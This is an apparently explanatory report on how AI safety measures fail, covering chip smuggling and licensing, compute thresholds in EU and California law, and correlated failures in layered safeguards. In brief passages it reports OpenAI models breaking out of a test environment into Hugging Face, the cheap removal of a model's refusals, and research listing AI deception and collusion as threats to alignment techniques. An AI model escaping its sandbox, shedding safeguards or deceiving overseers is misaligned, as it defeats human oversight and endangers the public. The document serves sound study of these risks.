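Smugglers have to deceive the people who run a licensing system, but those people can weaken it themselves, either openly by granting more licenses or quietly by not enforcing the rules. The H200 decision was made openly, so critics could read and dispute its conditions, and the bureau justified it as supporting US leadership in AI. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026, far fewer than smugglers appear to have moved.

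Licensing failures are harder to detect when the written rules don't change. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports claims by unnamed insiders that Commerce Department leaders obstructed smuggling investigations, and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI as their cases stalled. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the rules stayed in force but gave much less protection, and an exporter or a foreign government could not have learned this from reading them.

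Other institutions have partly compensated, but only after most of the known smuggling had happened. Grunewald reports that the Justice Department took over the Megaspeed investigation. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand the administration's enforcement records (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). On December 3, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about diverted chips, though McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers important questions still unanswered.

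A licensing authority can also weaken its own checks by delegating them to the companies it licenses. The bureau can't visit every data center in Southeast Asia, so it relies on exporters to investigate their customers, but exporters lose a sale if they find a problem. At the government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, one of its biggest customers in the region. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited later said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reports that US officials have pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks. The November rule requires exporters and data centers to do more due diligence, which increases the amount of checking but still leaves much of it to the companies being regulated.

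The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of where this can lead. The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify a new type of airliner before US airlines can fly it, but the law lets the agency delegate much of the work to employees whom the manufacturer pays. Boeing had added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020, after an 18-month investigation, that the agency had delegated too much to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two planes of this fully certified type, and the crashes killed 346 people.

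After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a repair the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, later than most other countries did. The grounding lasted 20 months. A license lets an authority stop every copy of a dangerous product at once, which is a strong form of repair, but the authority has to know that something is wrong and be willing to act.

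Aviation regulators have relied on delegation for decades while flying became extremely safe, and a manufacturer's engineers usually know the plane best. Delegation failed for the 737 MAX because nobody independent of Boeing fully understood the part that mattered most. A regulator that licensed AI developers would probably face a worse version of this problem, since most of the people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

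### Laws that can outlast an administration

The Asterisk essay starts from the possibility that the people running the executive branch won't want a safety law to work. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, lasted only until the first week of the next administration. The essay proposes writing protections into statute and giving courts, Congress and the states ways to act when federal agencies won't.

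Its main example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. Most existing protections cover employees who report illegal conduct, but an engineer who sees a model show dangerous abilities in testing may have no violation to report. The bill would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department issued no final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court.

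A hostile department could therefore delay a case for about six months but couldn't block it indefinitely by doing nothing. According to the essay, officials could instead rush out a badly reasoned rejection before the deadline. They would still have to take a position in public, so the failure would be visible.

The essay also proposes giving Congress its own technical experts again, which it had from 1972 until it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and paying for experts to help state attorneys general. It concedes that the second idea would need unusually favorable politics, that spreading authority would slow down a future administration with good policies, and that some states and Congresses would make poor choices.

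The 180-day route works because a particular person has suffered harm and wants to sue. When an agency drops a smuggling case, nobody is in that position. CNAS proposed two ways to give private citizens a financial reason to help enforce export controls. One is to pay informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does through a program that has helped it collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. The other is to let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Under the law CNAS used as its model, the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss such suits, so an administration could still block some of them.

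The essay's argument also bears on whether to license developers at all. Licensing gives the executive a lot of power over the companies that need a license, and the essay notes that the president and his allies have threatened to revoke broadcasters' licenses over critical coverage. The Commerce Department used its export powers to shut down Claude Fable 5 in a single evening. An agency that could suspend a developer's license at will might use that power to protect the public from a reckless company, or to punish a company for criticizing the government. Legislators would have to distinguish between these uses in advance, when they write the law.

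### Who benefits and what goes underground

A common objection to licensing is that it protects established companies from competition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licenses for AI developers would concentrate the industry further and would be hard to enforce as training costs fell. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made a similar argument that year about the concentration of power. OpenAI's support for licensing did not ease this concern.

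The chip rules partly support the objection. In the five newly covered countries, qualifying buyers with US headquarters don't need a license, although the exporter has to report the sale. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a license to buy the same chips that a qualifying American competitor can install in Malaysia without one. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, finds that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with industry, and warns about the growing burden of compliance. That burden presumably falls hardest on companies too small to employ export lawyers.

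Supporters can answer that training a frontier model already costs so much that few new companies attempt it, and that a license required only for the most dangerous models would leave everyone else alone. Anderljung and colleagues proposed this restriction. The answer is reasonable only while dangerous models remain expensive to build.

Licensing can also lead people to hide the activity it regulates. Epoch AI attributes some of the growth in smuggling to tighter controls, which made smuggling more profitable. The November 2026 rule could similarly push Chinese companies that rent chips toward smuggled ones. A data center that rents chips to a Chinese company knows who the customer is, can limit what the customer does and can cut off service the same day. If the company buys smuggled chips instead, the US can no longer end its access to them.

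That would be a bad trade for each chip involved, but renting also gave Chinese companies access to a very large amount of computing. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Whether the rule helps depends on how many renters can replace what they lose with smuggled chips, and on how much legal renting moves to data centers just below the threshold.

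### The five questions for chip licenses

The size of each failure depends on the number and quality of the chips. It ranges from a few hundred old chips to more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the largest alleged case. With a license on model weights, every failure would give the recipient the model's full capability.

A successful smuggling method spreads easily, since anyone can register a shell company, but each smuggler still has to find and move the chips. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because smugglers combine several tactics. A failure inside the licensing agency spreads much faster, because a decision to stop enforcing a rule applies to everyone at once.

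Failures of export controls are hard to detect, but easier to detect than a private jailbreak. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so sellers advertise, and journalists can interview them. Even so, the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is more than five times the low end. The agency's own failures may stay hidden until employees talk to reporters.

The government can revoke licenses, prosecute smugglers and add countries to the list, as it did in November, but it can't retrieve chips already running in China. CNAS recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove where the chip is, so investigators could learn which chips are missing and who sold them. CSIS suggests certifying distributors and requiring approved shipping companies. These changes would help with future shipments.

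The side effects include higher costs for legitimate buyers, more business for smugglers and friction with countries on the list. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that fines are rising while government training for exporters has slowed, so honest companies are more likely to be fined for mistakes that an official might once have helped them avoid.

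## Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold uses the amount of computation spent on training to identify which models need closer attention, whereas export controls restrict who can buy computing power. Lawmakers chose this measure because more training computation has usually produced a more capable model, and because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold can stop covering dangerous models without anyone breaking the law.

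### Estimating training computation

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

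A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

which is just under the European Union's line of 10²⁵. The same model would cross the line after about 24 trillion tokens. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P is the number in use.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers estimate compute from their hardware use. Developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. At half their top speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have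 used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

### The lines in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable in existence and therefore poses "systemic risk." The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold, which can be before training begins. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks. Open-weight models are not exempt from these requirements.

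The presumption can be wrong in either direction, so a developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer can't avoid the category by citing its safeguards. This is sensible, since safeguards can be much easier to remove than the capabilities they restrict.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations until August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect a week before that date postponed some other parts of the Act but not these (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September,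 after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including any later training by the developer. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its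 models internally.

Only these large developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, although smaller companies above the compute threshold also have duties under the law. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) adds that the state's Attorney General enforces the law, which took effect in January 2026.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a federal threshold, requiring developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a brittle failure because one signature removed the whole requirement. California's legislature would have to pass another law to undo SB 53, although Congress could override the state law.

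### How a threshold loses track of danger

Better algorithms wear a threshold down steadily. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a little less than a threefold fall each year. If an ability first appears in a model that took C₀ operations to train, and the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, the ability drops below a threshold T after

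t = log(C₀ / T) / log(r)

years. An ability that first appears at 10²⁶ operations therefore falls below the EU's line in log(10) / log(3), or about 2.1 years. After that, a developer can produce an equally capable model without notifying anyone. The estimate of eight months could be as low as five or as high as 14, which would make the delay anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years. The rate may also have changed since 2023. If it reached tenfold a year, the delay would be one year.

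This rate is separate from the fall in the price of using AI models, though the two are easily confused. A company can charge less per answer because its chips are cheaper or because it accepts a smaller profit, and neither changes how many operations went into training. Cheaper chips also lower the cost of training a model above the threshold, but they don't change whether a given model is above it.

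DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025, made the problem obvious. It rivaled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, but its base model was trained with only a third of the compute set as the EU AI Act's threshold. The base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The law firm Pinsent Masons discussed the implications for the Act's threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) attributes the weakening of the threshold to greater efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning.

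Kimi K2.5 is a more worrying case from 2026. Evaluators likened its dangerous capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.5. Moonshot's published figures, 32 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens, give roughly 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could have pushed the total over 10²⁵, and Anthropic has not published a compute figure for Opus 4.5, so the comparison doesn't yield a rate. But it suggests that a model close to the 10²⁵ threshold, and perhaps below it, can have abilities that another company considers dangerous enough to guard with classifiers.

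Distillation means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the operations used to generate those answers, unless the answers are publicly available, but not the operations used to train the larger model. For example, if a model with a trillion parameters took 10²⁶ operations to train, generating 100 billion tokens with it takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²³ in all. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including those 100 billion, takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The counted total is 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, even though some of the smaller model's ability came from a model trained with ten times the threshold.

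The exclusion exists because a company that distills a rival's model usually can't find out how much computation the rival used. But it also lets a developer use distillation to benefit from a huge training run without taking on the duties that come with one.

Developers can also use more computation when people use a model, by having it reason for longer before it answers. Neither law counts this computation. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined longer reasoning with distillation, by training an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training raised the number of competition mathematics problems the model solved from 8 to 15 out of 30, and making it reason for longer raised the number to 17. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, less than a 200,000th of the computation used to train the original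 model. Thirty problems is a small test, and the gains may be smaller in other subjects because longer reasoning helps a lot in competition mathematics.

Later training by the same developer counts toward the total, and its share has grown quickly. DeepSeek used about 5 percent as many chip-hours to turn its base model into R1 as it had used to train the base. Six months later, xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart showing about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the initial training. A developer's estimate of the total before training can therefore be far too low, so the Commission expects the developer to keep counting for as long as it develops the model.

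Later training by somebody else mostly doesn't count. The Commission's view is that a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model at the EU's threshold, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The evaluators who stripped Kimi K2.5's refusals spent less than $500. At $2 an hour, $500 buys 250 hours on an H100, or about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations at half the chip's peak speed. That is less than a four-thousandth of the computation that would have made them responsible for a new model.

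The European Commission set the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute because it expected a modification of that size to change the model's risks significantly. It admits that few modifications currently reach that threshold. A low threshold would impose a developer's duties on thousands of companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, so a high one is reasonable for deciding who must do the paperwork. But it is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals changes what people can do with it far more than most large modifications would.

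### How many models each line covers

The Commission explained the threshold in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. The number of models has since grown. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will exceed each threshold by projecting the total compute used for AI and dividing it among training runs of different sizes.

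| Line | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These counts cover models worldwide, and not all of them fall under either law. Some developers don't offer their models in Europe, for example. But the forecast also misses some models, because it relies on a database of notable ones. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

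A fixed compute threshold can cover a growing number of models that are well behind the leaders, while missing models that better algorithms have given dangerous abilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem and worsen the second.

How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise with their training computation, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year. One meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall about threefold a year. If both started at 10²⁵ operations, the first would be at least 144 times the second after two years.

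The AI Act mainly pursues the first aim. The Commission's guidelines say that the ability a model needs to count as one of the most advanced will change over time. A model could then stop posing systemic risk in the legal sense while remaining just as able to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks has the same weakness, since its ratings fall as ordinary models improve. The best argument for a moving standard is that society adapts. An older model becomes less dangerous as people repair the software flaws it can find. The argument is weaker for biology, where defenses such as vaccines take much longer to develop.

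### Hooker's criticism and the defense of thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 outperformed BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022. Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the field and an index that combines computation with other signs of risk.

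Heim and Koessler defend a more limited role for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They treat the threshold as a first filter that identifies models worth examining, not as a way to decide which safeguards a model needs. Compute is more practical than the alternatives for this purpose because it is easy to calculate, a developer knows it in advance, and an outsider can partly check it against records of chip use. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

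Later evidence supports Hooker's account of how thresholds go wrong. R1 and Kimi K2.5 both performed well for the computation they used. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than the weaker GPT-4.5, because the company put more of its effort into later training on a smaller model. If so, ranking even one company's models by training computation would place GPT-4.5 above the more capable GPT-5.

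This doesn't refute Heim and Koessler, who never claimed that computation measures danger precisely. Large runs still produce most of the leading models, and nobody has found another measure that developers can calculate before training. But a first filter should flag too many models rather than too few, because later tests can clear a harmless model, while a dangerous one that the filter misses may never be officially tested. The EU can correct a miss only by designating the model, and it first has to learn what the model can do.

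A filter also needs staff to examine the models it catches. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect. If most of the 165 models in the median forecast fell under its remit, each person would have to cover four or five. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The defense of thresholds is sound in principle, but it assumes a capable second stage of review, which Europe has only begun to build.

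### Thresholds that would fail better

The simplest improvement is to let officials change the threshold without passing a new law. The AI Act requires the Commission to do this when necessary to keep up with technology, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. So far this power has not helped. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for developers to contest the result.

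LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the European Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. As of April, the Commission had not committed to a change. Its *Article 51* page, which shows the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵.

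California has a weaker updating power but a fixed timetable. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The deadline lets anyone see whether the department has neglected to report. The best arrangement would probably combine California's timetable with the Commission's authority to act.

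A threshold can also be tied to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would give a regulator a steady workload. But companies often keep the size of their largest runs secret, so a developer might not know where the threshold was. The threshold would also rise as the largest runs grew, so a growing number of dangerous abilities would appear in models below it.

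Other criteria can catch some of what a compute threshold misses. The AI Act lets the Commission consider the number of users when it designates a model below the threshold, which makes sense for harms that depend on reach, such as manipulation. User numbers are of little use for judging the risk from weapons, where one user may be enough, and nobody can count the users of an open-weight model. California's revenue test shows which companies can afford to comply but not which are dangerous, and the legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

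Another approach is to put duties on developers instead of on individual models. SB 53 already does this in its whistleblower protections. Once a company has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations, the law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including small ones distilled to far below that threshold. A law could extend this approach to testing and incident reports, perhaps using a company's total spending on AI research to decide which companies are covered.

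Rules of this kind would go out of date more slowly, because a company at the frontier tends to keep spending heavily even as each ability gets cheaper. They would not cover a small company that distills someone else's model or a person who retrains a downloaded one. A low compute threshold could cover some of these cases if models above it needed only a brief test for dangerous abilities, and the full duties applied only to models that showed them. The EU already uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose, but the duties there concern documentation and copyright.

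### The five questions for compute thresholds

When a compute threshold fails, a model goes without public scrutiny, but the failure does not directly release a dangerous ability. How much this matters depends on what the developer would have done without the law. A careful company may test a model below the threshold anyway, while a careless one may publish the model's parameters without checking for dangerous abilities.

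When a research group publishes a more efficient way to train models, every developer can train more capable models without crossing a compute threshold. These gains usually come in small steps, so the threshold loses coverage gradually, although the release of a single capable open-weight model can suddenly make the loss much larger.

An outdated threshold is close to a pure silent failure, because nothing breaks and a developer below the threshold has no duty to make itself known to regulators. Regulators may be poorly informed about developers above the threshold too. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet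 Yicai (2026).

In principle, the Commission can easily fix the rule by changing the threshold or designating a single model, but the review has been under discussion since at least July 2025. At a threefold annual rate, the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds with each year of delay. A new threshold can bring a hosted model under supervision even after its release, but it does little about existing copies of an open-weight model.

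Companies with unremarkable models above the compute threshold have to prepare risk assessments, which regulators then have to spend time reading. A developer near the threshold has a reason to stay just below it or to distill a larger model instead, and its customers may take the absence of legal duties as a sign that the model is safe.

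## What happens when measures are stacked

Developers and governments rarely rely on a single safety measure, so the harm from a failure depends on the other measures in place. Layering measures, known as defense in depth, is a basic principle of nuclear safety, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for advanced AI. The paper starts from the US nuclear regulator's definition, which is to use multiple independent layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon." In a nuclear plant, the layers include access controls, physical barriers, backup safety systems and emergency response.

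Ee and colleagues illustrate the need for layers with an accident in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the breakup made two others ineffective, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent the explosion.

The fourth mechanism justified the designers' caution, but the loss of the other three shows how layers can protect less than expected. Three independent breakdowns on the same day would have been very unlikely, but here one accident caused all three. This is a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail for one shared reason. It is usually pictured with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each layer is a slice, its holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident normally happens only when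 the holes in all the slices line up. A common cause is a hole that runs through several slices.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose two layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, both miss the same request 1 percent of the time, and ten such layers would all miss one request in ten billion. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses this example to explain the appeal of layering, since ten mediocre techniques would be far safer than one good technique that fails 1 percent of the time. But if the ten always failed together, the combined failure rate would still be 10 percent.

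Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers describe the overlap with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. If each layer fails with probability q, the chance that all n layers fail is roughly

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If each layer fails 10 percent of the time and a fifth of those failures have a shared cause, two layers fail together 0.02 + 0.08² of the time, or about 2.6 percent. A third layer lowers this to about 2.05 percent, but even ten layers can't bring it below 2 percent, because the shared cause defeats all of them at once. Halving the shared portion (to a β of 0.1) would help more than adding eight layers, since two layers would then fail together about 1.8 percent of the time.

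Layers can also fail together simply because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older result from software reliability to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that each of two layers fails on case x, then the chance that both fail is

average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

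The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. Suppose half of dangerous requests are crude and each layer misses 1 percent of them, while the other half are subtle and each layer misses 19 percent. Each layer still misses 10 percent overall. But 1.8 percent of dangerous requests get past both layers, almost twice the 1 percent a developer would expect from multiplying the two averages.

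Few developers publish figures like these for their own safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

How much protection a safety measure adds depends on the measures already in place. Suppose a developer has a classifier that misses 10 of every 100 dangerous requests and is choosing a second measure to add. The first candidate misses only 5 in 100, but the classifier misses all five of those too, so five requests still get through. The second candidate misses 30 in 100, but for unrelated reasons, so it misses only about three of the classifier's ten. It fails six times as often as the first candidate on its own, yet gives better protection when combined with the classifier. The first candidate would be better only if the classifier also missed fewer than three of its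 five misses.

Several of these measures can fail from the same cause. Someone who steals a hosted model's parameters escapes its classifiers, monitoring and account bans at once, and can then remove its refusals at little expense. Of the technical measures, only filtering the training data would still offer some protection. Legal measures can also share a cause of failure. More efficient training keeps more models below a compute threshold and lets buyers of smuggled chips do more with each one.

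### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among alignment techniques, which are meant to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail, and used the research literature to judge which conditions threatened which techniques.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: people rate a model's answers, another AI system rates them against written principles, or a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that it learns more than the supervisor knows (weak-to-strong generalization). In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI helpers and trains a stronger system on the combined result. Representation engineering finds and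 alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

The table gives Dung and Mai's judgments, with "yes" where the condition could defeat the technique. "High cost" means developers may be unwilling to accept the expense or the loss of performance. "Emergent misalignment" is broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. "Hard to judge" means checking work is not much easier than doing it. "Poor carryover" means a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

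| Technique | High cost | Sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Poor carryover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
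| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that fit current training share five weaknesses, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ from these three, but mainly because they would replace the usual training methods, which also makes them expensive. A technique adds no protection if no company is willing to pay for it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue such techniques.

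They consider combining debate with representation engineering more immediately promising because, according to the table, the only weakness the two clearly share is poor carryover. But when they wrote, they knew of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose model.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its yes-or-no table makes the results look firmer than they are. A "yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition. Two techniques vulnerable to deception might fail on different models, and two with no "yes" in common might share a weakness the table doesn't list. Some entries are also disputable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification "no" for both deception and collusion, but the accompanying discussion treats it as open to both. The analysis leaves out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which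 Dung and Mai consider promising layers because they work so differently.

Its main value may be that it raises the question. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published documents that endorse defense in depth, but Dung told the magazine Foom that nobody had thought very systematically about what the approach requires.

### Experiments on independence

The classic test of independence concerned ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This works well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.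 Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than chance would predict, even though the programmers had not communicated. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which produced 48 programs good enough to test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different companies' agents did not solve the problem. When two programs from different agent systems both sometimes failed, more than half of those pairs failed on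 exactly the same cases.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This natural mistake appeared in programs in all three languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst group on 419. But based on the published failure rates, groups of three independent programs would have averaged less than one failure. Voting removed most of the unusual errors and left the common ones, as the beta factor formula predicts. The experiment used a single specification, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

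Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was less than 30 percent.

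Language models also share errors outside programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. If that continues, replacing each AI-based layer with a more accurate one could make the layers less independent. Ghanem attributes some of the overlap between companies' models to training on much of the same public text, so buying a second classifier from another vendor may add less diversity than it seems to.

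These studies mostly measured voting, but a safety stack usually works by veto, in which any one layer can block a request. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. The vote did worse because models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. If the task had been to spot dangerous requests, and one objection were enough to block them, the group would have missed only 1.6 percent.

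When any layer can veto a request, false alarms also accumulate. If ten layers each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 10 percent. Diversity among the layers therefore helps a stack catch more attacks but also makes it block more harmless requests. A fallback model like Fable 5's limits the disruption to users, as would a human reviewer for disputed requests.

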